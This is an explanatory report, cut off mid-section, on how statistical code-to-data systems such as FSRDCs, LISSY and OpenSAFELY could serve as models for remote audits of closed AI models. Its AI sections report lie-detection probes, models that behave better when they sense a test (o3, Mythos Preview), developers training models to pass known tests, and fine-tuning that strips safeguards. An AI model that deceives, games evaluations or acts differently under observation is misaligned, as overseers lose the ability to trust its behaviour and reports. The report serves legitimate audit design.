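# Code-to-data research environments as precedents for remote audits of AI models

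## What code-to-data research is and what a model audit would ask of it

Code-to-data research lets researchers study confidential information without taking possession of it. A researcher writes a program, sends it to run where the information is held, and gets back only approved results. A system that works this way is called a code-to-data environment. Statistical offices have run such systems for more than twenty years so that outsiders can analyse records about people and firms. Writers on AI governance now ask whether outside auditors could study a company's closed AI model in the same way.

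An economist in Norway might want to know how much an extra year of schooling adds to income. The best evidence is in the national tax returns registry, which she is not allowed to see. She can use it through microdata.no, an online service that also holds registers of education and employment. She types the commands for a regression, a calculation that estimates how income rises with schooling, and the service runs it on the records and returns the estimate. According to OsloMet's *Registry data from Statistics Norway*, a guide for university staff, the records are complete apart from the direct identifiers, but researchers can neither view nor download them.

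Suppose an auditor, an outside person or organisation that examines an AI model, suspects that a company's chatbot sometimes lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. Because a mistaken chatbot can produce the same sentence as a lying one, the auditor would like to tell them apart by examining the numbers that the model computes while it answers. The developer, the company that built the model, keeps those numbers secret, partly because they could help a competitor copy the model.

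The economist and the auditor both want a small result from a large body of confidential information. The economist has no interest in any single taxpayer, so the statistical office can protect the individuals and release the averages. The auditor, however, wants to learn about the protected model itself. The developer also has a large stake in what the audit finds, unlike the statistical office, which has none in how much schooling raises earnings.

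### How outsiders work on confidential records

The economist works with microdata, which Statistics Norway defines as data on individual units, such as people or businesses. The custodian is the organisation that holds the confidential material and controls access to it. In an audit of a closed model, the custodian is normally the developer.

In remote execution, the researcher submits a program and the custodian runs it, without the researcher seeing the data. *Off-site access Controlled Remote Execution (CRE)* describes a simple version at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. Researchers write their code using files that have the real dataset's structure but no real values, then email the code to the bank. Staff run it on the real data, check the results and email them back. In remote access, the researcher logs in to the custodian's machines through a secure connection and sees the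 real records on screen, but cannot copy them. sdcTools' *Remote access issues*, a chapter of a handbook for statistical offices, compares this to sending pictures of the screen and none of the data.

Either way, nothing leaves before output checking, the review of results for confidential information. Results can reveal such information without naming anyone. For example, sdcTools says a checker should stop the residuals of a regression. A residual is the difference between, for example, a person's actual income and the income the regression predicts, so anyone who can work out the prediction can add the residual to it and recover the actual income. Statisticians would call a list of residuals a disclosive output, meaning that someone could learn protected information from it, alone or in combination with other results. The methods for preventing this, such as suppressing small counts and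 rounding, are called statistical disclosure control. People do much of this work by hand, but microdata.no applies its controls automatically. *Safe Data Technologies Validation Server Prototype* (Mendonca, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype for United States tax data that adds random noise to every result.

Custodians commonly plan all this with the Five Safes, a framework that the UK Office for National Statistics developed in 2003. Ritchie, in *The 'Five Safes'*, puts it as five questions:

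- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data?
- Safe people: can the custodian trust these researchers to use it properly?
- Safe settings: does the facility limit unauthorised use?
- Safe data: how much could the data themselves disclose about someone?
- Safe outputs: could the results disclose anything confidential?

Ritchie insists that each answer is a matter of degree, and that a custodian can accept a weak answer to one question if the others are strong. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English health records, is an example. The Bennett Institute's *The 'Five Safes' Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* acknowledges that patient records are inherently unsafe even without names, and the platform compensates by letting researchers see only aggregated results.

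A developer could put most of these questions to an auditor with little change of wording, but "safe data" is harder to apply. A statistical office can delete names, group ages into bands and still have a file worth analysing. If a developer altered its model in a comparable way, the auditor would be examining a different model from the one customers use. More of the protection would then have to come from the people, the setting and the outputs.

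### What is inside a model

A language model processes text through a long series of arithmetic operations. It splits the text into short pieces called tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own stored numbers and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token.

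The weights are the model's stored numbers. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model answers questions. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, has about 70 billion weights. Activations are the numbers each layer computes as the model runs, and they change with every input. A gradient measures, for each weight, how fast some quantity, such as the model's error on a sentence, would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Training consists largely of computing gradients and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Weights, activations and gradients together are the model internals.

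An auditor with access to internals can do three things that text alone does not permit.

**Training a probe.** A probe is a small classifier that reads activations. To build a lie probe, the auditor collects replies already known to be honest or dishonest, records the activations h at some layer for each reply, and fits a formula such as p = σ(w · h + b). The auditor's program learns w, a list of numbers; b is a constant, and σ converts the total into the probability that the reply is a lie. This is logistic regression, which the economist would recognise. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight published probes, all linear ones of this general kind.

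In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much activations help probes detect lies. They instructed four open models to answer either honestly or deceptively when users asked whether statements were true. They scored each probe by the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and the activations of a single layer. With 3,000 transcripts and that layer, they averaged 0.98, and adding more layers barely improved the score.

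Those figures are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. On new kinds, Goyal and colleagues found that the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. One possible reason is that a probe trained on models instructed to deceive partly detects the instruction. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, found a similar drop when they moved from models told to lie to models trained to lie. They built 13 models with hidden beliefs, including some that assumed the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. Detectors that read activations or word probabilities had a median accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies and 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones, where 0.50 is equivalent to guessing. The test in the opening example could therefore give the auditor a clue, but Cooney and colleagues conclude that no current detector supports a confident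 claim about what a model believes.

In **steering**, the auditor changes the model's activations during a run. If v is a direction in the activations associated with a concept, the auditor replaces the activation h with h + αv and observes how the model's behaviour changes. A negative α suppresses the concept. Steering tests whether information that a probe has found in the model affects its behaviour.

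In **fine-tuning**, the auditor trains the model further on new examples, which changes its weights, to find abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safeguards.

Two of these three operations alter the model, one for the length of a run and the other permanently, whereas the economist never needs to alter a tax record. The custodian would therefore have to offer a disposable copy of the model as well as a way to read the original.

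### Why auditors ask for more than text

Casper and colleagues supplied the argument that later papers build on and much of the vocabulary. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each word. White-box access, in their strict sense, is unrestricted, so an auditor could copy the weights. They also describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which auditors can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy its weights. This is a code-to-data environment, though they don't use that name. Many writers now count it as white-box access too, since the auditor can still read and change the model's internals.

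Casper and colleagues mainly argue that black-box tests can show that a failure exists, by finding an input that triggers it, but cannot show that none exists, because nobody can try every input. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. They illustrate the alternative, examining the model's internals, with sycophancy, the habit of pandering to a user's views. An auditor could ask many questions as a liberal and as a conservative and find no pandering, but this would prove little. It would be much stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations which kind of user was asking, since a model cannot tailor its answers to information it does not represent. They admit that methods for reading internals are imperfect.

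*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research and the auditing institute AVERI, makes a more pressing version of the argument. It starts from evaluation awareness, meaning that models can often tell a test from real use and may behave better in the test. In an experiment with OpenAI's model o3, researchers deleted the passages of its written reasoning in which it speculated about being tested, and the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Written reasoning also does not reveal all evaluation awareness. In the activations of its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic found unspoken signs of it at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Steering that model and Claude Opus 4.6 against such signals somewhat increased certain kinds of misbehaviour.

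Apollo Research therefore asks for activations, fine-tuning, unedited reasoning, a version of the model with fewer safeguards, and any steering tool that the developer uses in its own tests. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in how much access evaluators get. The o3 experiment also required only editing text, which is a smaller request than access to activations. The Mythos figures are better evidence for giving auditors access to a model's internals.

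How much access an auditor needs also depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues used probes to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups, and access to internals barely helped, because the difference shows in the outputs and an auditor can measure it with more queries. In practice, outsiders get little access whatever the question. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often had only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and days rather than weeks to use it.

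### Secure enclaves and attestation

Remote execution leaves the custodian in charge of the machine, so an auditor needs a way to know what ran on it. One technical solution is a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key it creates at start-up and destroys at shutdown. It also computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a second key, derived from secrets the manufacturer burned into the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation. Before sending anything to the enclave, each party checks that the fingerprint matches the software it agreed to.

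The parties must still trust the chip maker, and they must assume that it is not colluding with the cloud provider and that the approved software has no leaks of its own. Attestation of the software does not by itself show that the weights inside the enclave are those of the model the public uses, and someone must still decide whether the results are safe to release. Estimates of the overhead differ. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls it impractical to run large models entirely inside enclaves, because of memory limits and slow performance. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, but their pilot used one of Google's lighter models on a single graphics chip, and they leave clusters of machines to future work.

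### Send the code in, or bring the auditor in

One camp would build on these precedents by having auditors send their code to the developer. The auditor would develop tests on a mock version of the model, submit them to run on the real one, and receive approved results. Trask and colleagues, who work at Google, the software non-profit OpenMined and several evaluation bodies, support this approach. If it works, many auditors could examine many models without joining the group of people each developer trusts.

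The other camp would embed an assessor inside the developer, with access close to that of staff. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) already draws on one such exercise. Casper and colleagues, who regard both routes as workable, compare embedded assessors to the inspectors whom the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to nuclear sites. They expect on-site work to be more flexible and less likely to leak the model, since a remote interface may return numbers from which an outsider can reconstruct weights. Goyal and colleagues frame the choice as one between a small group of well-informed insiders and a large body of auditors with more independence but less access.

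The two camps part on these questions:

- Which results would give the model away, and can a reviewer catch a set of requests that look harmless one at a time?
- Should release depend on a mathematical limit on leakage or on rules that a reviewer applies?
- Can auditors write working code on fake data and small stand-in models?
- Can exploratory research, where each finding suggests the next experiment, survive a wait for approval at every step?
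- How would an auditor know that the developer ran the code on the right model and returned the true result?
- If the developer should not host the system and approve the requests, who should?

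## How statistical agencies let outsiders analyse confidential records

Statistical agencies began to let outsiders analyse confidential records because files that are safe to publish lack much of the detail researchers need. Agencies have offered access through supervised rooms, systems that queue jobs researchers submit remotely, and remote desktops. These methods differ in how much the researcher sees and how much the agency has to spend on protecting the records.

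### The room, the job queue and the remote desktop

The supervised room, or research data centre, came first. As sdcTools describes it, the agency removes names and addresses from the records, preferably cuts the file down to the variables the project needs, and puts it on a computer without internet, email or working USB ports. The researcher can look at individual records and try one model after another, but she cannot take a result home until staff have checked it. The agency pays for the room, the equipment and constant supervision. The researcher has to travel, which is a serious drawback even in a country as small as the Netherlands.

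With remote execution, researchers can stay at their desks, but they no longer see the records. If the agency does its checks by hand, staff read each script for commands that would print records and later check the results, which takes a great deal of their time. Researchers usually try several models before settling on one, and staff have to check every script because they can't know which will be the final one. A researcher may wait days to learn that she mistyped a variable name, which is one reason custodians such as the Bundesbank hand out test files.

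Remote access lets a researcher see the records from her own office. The agency still has to check her results, and it can no longer watch who else is looking at the screen. To address this, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) requires researchers to connect from a fixed internet address at an approved location, according to *About the Agency* on the SAP Portal, the federal website for data applications. For the most restricted data, that location must have a locked room that only designated people can enter.

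Agencies back this with contracts, which they prefer the researcher's institution to sign as well. If one researcher breaks the rules, the agency can shut out her whole university, so her colleagues have a reason to care how she behaves.

An AI developer might worry less than a statistical agency about what people see on a screen, because an auditor cannot memorise 70 billion weights the way a researcher can memorise a neighbour's salary. But an auditor could remember how the developer designed and trained the model. Output checking would not prevent this, so the developer would have to rely on vetting and penalties.

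### One project through the US research data centres

The United States has a large network of secure, supervised rooms called Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs). They are mostly on university campuses and in Federal Reserve Banks, and the Census Bureau manages them with the host institutions. The first opened in Boston in 1994, and there were 37 by December 2025, according to the New York City Independent Budget Office's *Changes in Federal Data Access* (2025).

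**Proposal.** The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026) describes a sample project in which an economist traces imported goods from American ports to the firms that receive them. Her proposal must name every dataset, set out the equations she will estimate and describe the results she hopes to take away. The project must also benefit the Bureau, because Title 13, the law that protects census records, admits outsiders only as temporary staff who assist the Bureau's own work. She might promise a report on how far port records overstate imports. Files on firms generally contain federal tax information. To use that information, she must offer at least two such benefits, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also reviews her request.

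**Review.** At least two subject specialists read the proposal, and other reviewers examine policy, disclosure risk and the availability of the data. The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* lists seven criteria:

- The purpose is statistical.
- The law and the agreements with data providers allow the use.
- The project benefits the Bureau.
- The researcher can protect confidentiality in the results.
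- Public data would not be enough.
- The project is feasible.
- The project does not endanger public trust in the Bureau.

The Bureau decides within 12 weeks, though other data owners can take longer. According to the *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026), the portal then publishes the abstracts and researchers' names for approved projects, and the unmet criteria for refused ones. A similar register for AI audits would show how often a developer refused auditors and why.

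**Vetting.** Once the Bureau has approved the project, the economist applies for Special Sworn Status. She gives fingerprints, completes training and has a background investigation that includes an interview. She must have lived in the United States for three of the past five years. The Bureau tells applicants to allow at least three to four months, so with the project review she could wait six or seven months before seeing a record. She then swears an oath that binds her for life. According to the FSRDC's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), anyone who discloses confidential information faces a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. Census employees face the same penalties.

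During analysis, the economist works at a terminal with no hard drive, connected to the Bureau's servers but not to the internet. She may use the records only for her project, and browsing them out of curiosity is illegal. She may not take handwritten notes away with her or tell a colleague outside whether an effect was positive. Even revealing that a particular firm is in the data counts as disclosure. The Bureau offers remote access to some experienced researchers, but not for projects that use tax information.

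**Disclosure review.** To publish, a researcher submits her results with a memo and statistics on the sample behind each estimate. An administrator at her centre and a disclosure avoidance officer check them, and she should expect to wait about six weeks. The wait is shorter if she asks to release only the sign and statistical significance of her estimates. The Bureau refuses results that fall outside the approved topic and strongly discourages requests for intermediate ones. It requires additional review if she requests more than 5,000 estimates from one sample, or more than one for every 30 people or firms in it. Because the Bureau keeps a running count, splitting the results into several requests does not avoid this review.

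An auditor who needs results to choose the next experiment would find it painful to wait six weeks for each release. The economist avoids this inside the room, where she can run as many regressions as she likes and waits only for results she wants to take out. With a job queue, she can't see any result until it has passed the check.

The Census Bureau does not charge researchers directly, but host institutions may pass on their costs. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) charges at least $3,000 per project and may add $1,800 for sworn status, according to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees* (2025). NCHS's *Fees and Invoicing* lists fees of $750 for a change to the proposal and $1,500 for a renewal after three years. The Bureau of Economic Analysis set its fee for projects approved in fiscal year 2027 at $7,744 for the first year and about $2,000 for each later year.

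Because the system relies on human reviewers, researchers' access also depends on an agency's money and staff. In its *Notice of Suspension of some Restricted Data Access* (2025), BLS cut off new applicants and current researchers from all its restricted data except the National Longitudinal Surveys of Youth because of limited resources. A year later, BLS (2026) was inviting applications but did not say whether the suspended projects had resumed. In June 2026 the SAP Portal still carried notices that the National Center for Education Statistics had stopped accepting and reviewing applications, and that the IRS had postponed its research programme with outsiders. Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026) found in *2026 Midyear Update* that the education centre had shrunk from about 100 staff in 2024 to 12 in July 2026.

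### One job through LISSY

LIS, the organisation behind the Luxembourg Income Study, holds comparable microdata on income and wealth from different countries. Its remote-execution system, LISSY, handles most jobs without human reviewers. LIS registers users for one year at a time.

Suppose a registered user wants to know how wages varied with years of education in Luxembourg in 2010, an example from LIS's *Job Submission*. She writes a short program in R, SAS, SPSS or Stata that refers to the data file by an alias, lu10p ("p" stands for persons). She never learns where the file is stored.

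LISSY first confirms the user's identity and scans the program. In Stata, the forbidden commands include "list", which prints individual records, and "dir", which shows the files in a folder. A request for the frequencies of a continuous variable also raises an alert. In a table of exact incomes, for example, most values would each belong to only one person, so the table would almost be a list of individuals. LISSY moves a suspicious job to a secure area for a person to examine, and the user gets the message "set for review". LIS asks users not to resubmit the job while they wait.

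If the program passes, LISSY runs it and checks the results. Results are most often held back because they are too long, so LIS advises users to split large jobs. Results that pass go to the user's registered email address, usually within a couple of minutes. A user who tries to view individual records can lose access.

LISSY is fast because people look only at the exceptions. The research data centres of Germany's statistical offices still do most of their checking by hand because, as sdcTools explains, automated systems block some procedures completely, whereas a person can consider the particular data and release part of the result. A list of forbidden commands also cannot catch every disclosure. For example, the average income of a group with one member is that member's income, and a researcher can calculate it with an ordinary command. A person or program therefore has to check the results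 as well as the code.

### Fixed rules and case-by-case judgement

European guidelines from 2009 and 2015 describe two ways of checking results. A reviewer using the rule-of-thumb model applies strict limits, while one using the principles-based model considers the whole context of the result.

Suppose a rule requires every released figure to cover at least ten people. A reviewer who follows it would withhold the average height of eight people, though releasing it would probably harm nobody. The same rule would allow a table showing that all twelve employees of a small firm tested positive for a disease, which reveals every employee's result. A reviewer who considers the context would probably release the average height and withhold the disease table, but this takes skill and time, and two reviewers may disagree. Fixed rules are quicker and more predictable, and software can apply them.

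An agency can combine fixed limits with review by a board. The FSRDC network applies fixed limits to ordinary results and sends riskier ones to a Disclosure Review Board. For small areas, officials often require the researcher to add random noise using a method they design for each case. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise from the Census Bureau's own statistics in June 2026. Outside researchers may still use it in papers that carry a disclaimer, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026).

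The table below shows three common checks applied to invented figures, with invented limits. The FSRDC network treats some of its real limits as confidential.

| Check | Requested result | Why the reviewer stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum count: at least 10 people or firms | Average income of the 4 surgeons in a district | Only 4 people stand behind the figure |
| Dominance: no firm may contribute more than 75% of a total | Total sales of 12 breweries: $100 million | The largest brewery accounts for $80 million |
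| Difference group: the people left over must also pass the minimum count | Total pay of 50 nurses ($2,000,000) and of the 49 who work full time ($1,975,000) | Subtraction gives the pay of the one part-time nurse: $25,000 |

The brewery total passes the minimum count, so the reviewer must test separately for dominance. The FSRDC handbook defines two tests. Under the (n,k) rule, a total is disclosive if the n largest contributors account for more than k percent of it. The table uses n = 1 and k = 75. Under the p-percent rule, a total is disclosive if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest one's share to within p percent.

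If the second-largest brewery sells $15 million, it can subtract its own sales from the $100 million total and conclude that its largest rival sells at most $85 million. The true figure is $80 million, so the estimate is only 6.25% too high. In general, if T is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the result fails when T − x₁ − x₂ is less than p percent of x₁. With p = 10, the brewery total fails because the remaining $5 million is less than $8 million, which is 10% of the largest brewery's sales.

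A reviewer can't judge each result alone, as the nurses' pay example shows. Both groups are large, and the problem appears only when someone subtracts one total from the other. German centres therefore require researchers to report the leftover group as well, and the FSRDC network requires sample sizes for every group that the results imply. Subtraction is the simplest attack that combines queries.

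### Code that a reviewer can check

A reviewer can apply these tests only if the researcher supplies the necessary figures. The German centres learned from several hundred projects that checking goes faster when the code follows a standard form. According to sdcTools, researchers there must:

- put every setting that staff need to change, such as a file path, in one place at the top of the program;
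- explain each step in comments and give variables unique, descriptive names;
- keep the log running throughout, and make sure that the code reproduces the output exactly;
- mark which results are for release and which are only for the reviewer, and show how they relate;
- print the unweighted number of cases behind every result, with a table of values for every chart;
- report the leftover group whenever they show results for a population and part of it, and the number of cases in every overlap between groups;
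- print the two highest values behind any sum in business or tax data;
- mark each result for release only once.

Charts must also be in a format from which nobody can extract the underlying values. The centres provide sample programs, and the common structure lets a new staff member take over a project without delay.

These rules shift much of the work from the reviewer to the researcher, whose program must produce evidence that its results are safe. An AI developer could require the same of an auditor's code, but would first have to decide what evidence to ask for. That is much less obvious for a set of activations than for a table of incomes, where the program can report a case count.

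### Custodians with little stake in the findings

These systems have probably lasted because the custodian has a legal duty to protect the people in the records and usually has no stake in what the research finds. The Census Bureau also has a practical reason for care, since people who fear exposure may stop answering its surveys. When it withholds a table, researchers have little reason to suspect that it is hiding an embarrassing result.

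This neutrality has limits. The Census Bureau warns that it may turn down projects on sensitive topics and expects proposals to avoid specific policy recommendations. Under the government-wide *Criteria for the Review and Disposition of Applications*, an agency can refuse a project that might weaken its ability to carry out its mission or collect data. An AI developer with a similar power could refuse almost any audit that might embarrass it.

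An agency's parent department can also have its own priorities. Pierson and colleagues argue that the Commerce Department's ban on noise seems to undermine the agencies' legal authority over how they protect data. Others see such choices as properly political. Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that Michael Hawes, who chaired a Census Bureau session on the order, called the balance between accuracy and confidentiality a policy decision.

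The economist's project also differs from an audit in how others may use the results. Title 13 prohibits using census records for regulatory purposes, and researchers may not use them to make decisions about a particular person or business. Firms can therefore hand over their figures without fear that a study will lead to action against them. An audit may well lead to action against the developer, which gives the developer a reason to resist it. Under a separate provision, the Census Bureau can grant sworn status to someone whom federal law requires to audit, inspect or investigate the bureau's own activities.

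## How OpenSAFELY runs analyses on health records that researchers never see

Family doctors (GPs) in England keep records of almost everyone's diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. OpenSAFELY lets researchers run programs on those records without seeing them. Like LISSY, it uses remote execution, but its users can see their summary results before anyone has cleared them for release. It also publishes a log of every program that runs on real patient data.

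The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford led the work on OpenSAFELY in 2020, when the government needed fast answers about COVID-19. GP records could provide those answers, but the public had reason to be wary. According to the Bennett Institute, an earlier effort to copy health data into a central database and send it out to many places had caused so much alarm that 3 million people opted out. OpenSAFELY's team points out that even with names removed, someone with a full set of records could find a celebrity's by searching for facts that are already public.

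The team therefore left the records where they were. Two companies, TPP and Optum (formerly EMIS), supply most GP practices with their record systems, and OpenSAFELY's software runs inside their data centres. The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024) reports 58 million full patient records there. The practices remain legally responsible for their raw records. NHS England is responsible for the research service and decides which projects may use the records. The British Medical Association, the Royal College of GPs and the campaign group medConfidential had objected to earlier national schemes, but all three wrote to the health secretary to support OpenSAFELY.

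### One study from proposal to publication

Since 2024, the Pharmacy First programme has let pharmacies in England treat seven common conditions, such as earache and sore throat, without a GP appointment. Viveck Kingsley and Milan Wiedemann of the Bennett Institute led a study of who used it and how well GP records captured the consultations.

Every project needs approval from a research ethics body and from NHS England, which requires researchers to show a likely public benefit. When the Pharmacy First study began, projects also had to concern COVID-19, so the study's public page, OpenSAFELY's *Analysis of the Pharmacy First element in the plan to restore access*, ties it to the recovery from the pandemic.

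Researchers then write code in two parts. The first part, in a query language called ehrQL, turns the raw records into a table with one row per patient. The Bennett Institute's *How (and why) we work with patient-level data in OpenSAFELY* (2026) illustrates this with atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. A researcher can't extract the date of every prescription as a separate row, but she can ask for the dates of each patient's first and last prescriptions and the total number. She has to decide what she needs before she extracts anything, and a reviewer can see from the code how she defined each variable. The second part, in R, Python or Stata, produces the tables, charts and statistical tests. Researchers keep both parts on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code.

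Researchers test their code on dummy data, random records with the same structure as the real ones, until it runs without errors. Since they write the code without seeing any patient's record, they can later publish it without exposing one.

OpenSAFELY next packs the code into a container, together with the other software it needs, and runs it automatically in the data centre. One of the study's runs is in the public log as job request 24920, under Kingsley's name. Each project has a configuration file that labels every output "highly sensitive" or "moderately sensitive". Researchers can never open highly sensitive files, such as the table of patients, though their code can use them. They can view moderately sensitive files, which should contain only summaries, on a restricted server.

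Researchers write these labels themselves, so a careless or dishonest researcher could mark a patient table as a summary. Airlock, the program in which they view results, partly guards against this by automatically restricting very large files and certain file types. The labels also appear in the public log.

In Airlock, a researcher can study her tables, change her code and run it again without waiting for a checker. But OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* forbids her to describe unreleased results to a colleague, copy them onto paper or let anyone else see them on her screen.

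A researcher who wants to take results out submits a request explaining why she needs each file, how many patients it covers and how she has protected them. She must also say how it relates to other tables, in case someone could combine them. If two checkers approve, the files move to a website where only members of her project can see them. According to the Bennett Institute's *Introducing Airlock* (2025), she also needs NHS England's approval to publish. NHS England therefore has a say in whether research on the health service's own programmes is published, and in this respect it resembles an AI developer more than most statistical offices do.

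The Pharmacy First team published a dashboard of results in October 2025 and later a paper. The Bennett Institute's *Researchers use OpenSAFELY to deliver first-ever large-scale analysis of Pharmacy First consultations* (2026) reports that the study covered more than 26 million records from 2,540 practices and found over 400,000 consultations in the programme's first year. By January 2025, only 36.3% of the consultations had a recorded condition, medication or both, and Kingsley, Wiedemann and colleagues warn that such gaps may limit evaluation of the programme.

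### Why OpenSAFELY rounds counts that are already large

Before requesting release, researchers must redact every count of 7 or fewer, then round the remaining counts to the nearest 5. They must calculate totals and percentages from the rounded counts. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* extends the redaction rule to any statistic that describes 7 or fewer patients, such as an average or a point on a chart. Researchers should usually remove maximum and minimum values too, because these often describe one identifiable person, such as the oldest patient in a table.

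At first OpenSAFELY recommended rounding counts only where a checker saw a particular risk. Its *Updated disclosure control guidance* (September 2023) extended the recommendation to all counts, because more and more projects were studying overlapping groups of patients and no checker could anticipate every pair of tables that someone might subtract from each other.

Suppose a researcher publishes the number of patients with a heart condition. She then notices that her definition left out one diagnosis code, adds it and publishes the new number. The figures below are invented.

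| Age | True count, first run | True count, second run | Published, first run | Published, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 6 | 7 | [REDACTED] | [REDACTED] |
| 31–40 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 25 |
| 41–50 | 58 | 61 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 87 | 92 | 85 | 85 |

If she had only redacted the small counts, anyone could have subtracted 23 from 24 and learned that exactly one patient aged 31 to 40 entered the table because of the new code, even though both releases would have looked safe. That patient's GP might have recognised them. After rounding, the two published figures are the same. A reader knows only that each true count lies between 23 and 27, so the new code could have added between zero and four patients.

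The published total is the sum of the rounded counts. If the researcher had published the true total of 87 beside the true counts of 23 and 58, a reader could have recovered the redacted 6.

Rounding makes the difference between two runs less exact, but doesn't always hide it. If the second run had found 63 patients aged 41 to 50, she would have published 65, and a reader could have worked out that the code added between one and nine people. OpenSAFELY warns researchers that after a small change like this, they may have to wait until enough patients have moved between practices before rerunning the study.

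The 2023 guidance also raised the threshold for redaction from 5 to 7. Under the old threshold, the smallest counts a researcher could release were 6 and 7, which both round to 5, so a published 5 meant the true count was one of those two. Now the smallest published figure is 10, which could stand for anything from 8 to 12.

Rounding makes results less accurate, but OpenSAFELY's team has found that it rarely affects their interpretation, because the studies cover so many patients. Some rates need finer treatment. In survival estimates, for example, zero deaths must look different from a few. For these rates, researchers can use "midpoint 6" rounding, which leaves zero unchanged, turns 1 to 6 into 3, turns 7 to 12 into 9, and so on.

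Under a separate rule, researchers may not release anything that could identify a GP practice or a local authority, so they can't use the platform to expose a particular practice for poor care. An AI audit could hardly work under such a rule, since its purpose is to report on a particular company's model.

### Two checkers for every request

All users must hold the Office for National Statistics' researcher accreditation, which they gain by taking a course on data security and basic disclosure control. The checkers are researchers who use the platform themselves. The Bennett Institute's *The Opensafely Output Checking Service* describes the further course they take, run by the University of the West of England. To pass, they must review a set of sample requests and answer an essay question. The course also covers how to deal with a researcher who is unhappy about a refusal.

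The two checkers work independently and see the same results as the researcher, but not the patient records. They mark each file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected.

The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* gives the most detailed performance figures. The service received 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, and monthly requests rose from fewer than 10 to more than 40. The typical request contained five files. Checkers answered 91% of requests within seven days and 49% within two. They also recorded their time on 75 requests in late 2022. About 55% of reviews took less than 10 minutes, and about 95% took less than 30. A later account from the Bennett Institute, *Output checking helps to keep private data safe*, reports that most checks still take under 30 minutes and most replies under seven days. The current target for replies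 is five working days.

These times cover only the wait for the first reply, so a researcher who has to correct a file waits again. Even so, they are much shorter than the six weeks that users of the American research data centres should expect. One likely reason is that OpenSAFELY's researchers apply simple rules to their own tables before a checker sees them.

They often apply them badly. OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* gives approximate shares for the most common reasons for refusal:

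| Problem | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| Counts not rounded | 30% |
| Too little explanation of the output | 25% |
| Small counts not properly redacted | 20% |
| Underlying counts missing | 10% |
| Unsupported file type | 10% |

Many researchers round a count but forget to update the percentage they calculated from it. If a table rounds 58 patients out of 200 to 60 but still gives the share as 29%, a reader can recover the 58. Software could catch many such mistakes, though people still make the final decision. The Bennett Institute's *Exploring automated output checking with OpenSAFELY* (2021) discusses whether a program should alter risky results or only flag them, and how to account for risk that builds up across studies.

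Some of those decisions require human judgment as well as arithmetic. A count of zero is usually safe to publish, but a table showing that no man in some age group used condoms reveals something about every man in the group. The number of children a patient has might identify her in one study but not in another. Researchers can also ask for an exception to the rules if a result is important to their conclusions and the risk is very low, but OpenSAFELY rarely grants one.

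### A public log of every job

Anyone can read the log on the OpenSAFELY Jobs website. It shows, for example, that a University of Manchester researcher started job request 26291 at 17:49 on 12 June 2026 for a project on identifying pregnancies in the records. The log also names the researcher, shows whether the run succeeded and links to the code. The page for another job also gives the exact version of the code and the run time, three minutes and 27 seconds, and lists every output with its sensitivity label.

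A researcher who wanted to look up a neighbour would have to write the search into code that carries her name and that she must eventually publish. The log also discourages selective reporting. If she tried twenty definitions of a disease and reported only the one that gave the answer she wanted, other scientists could find the other nineteen in the code's history.

The log can't prevent either abuse, and it deters them only if researchers expect somebody to read it. Researchers may also keep their code private while they develop an analysis. They must publish it when they share results or, if they abandon the project, within 12 months of first running code on real records.

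AI auditors might need to delay publishing their code for a different reason, since a developer that knows the tests can train its model to pass them. They could still follow OpenSAFELY's example by logging each run immediately and publishing the code after the audit.

### More topics, new reviewers and a fee

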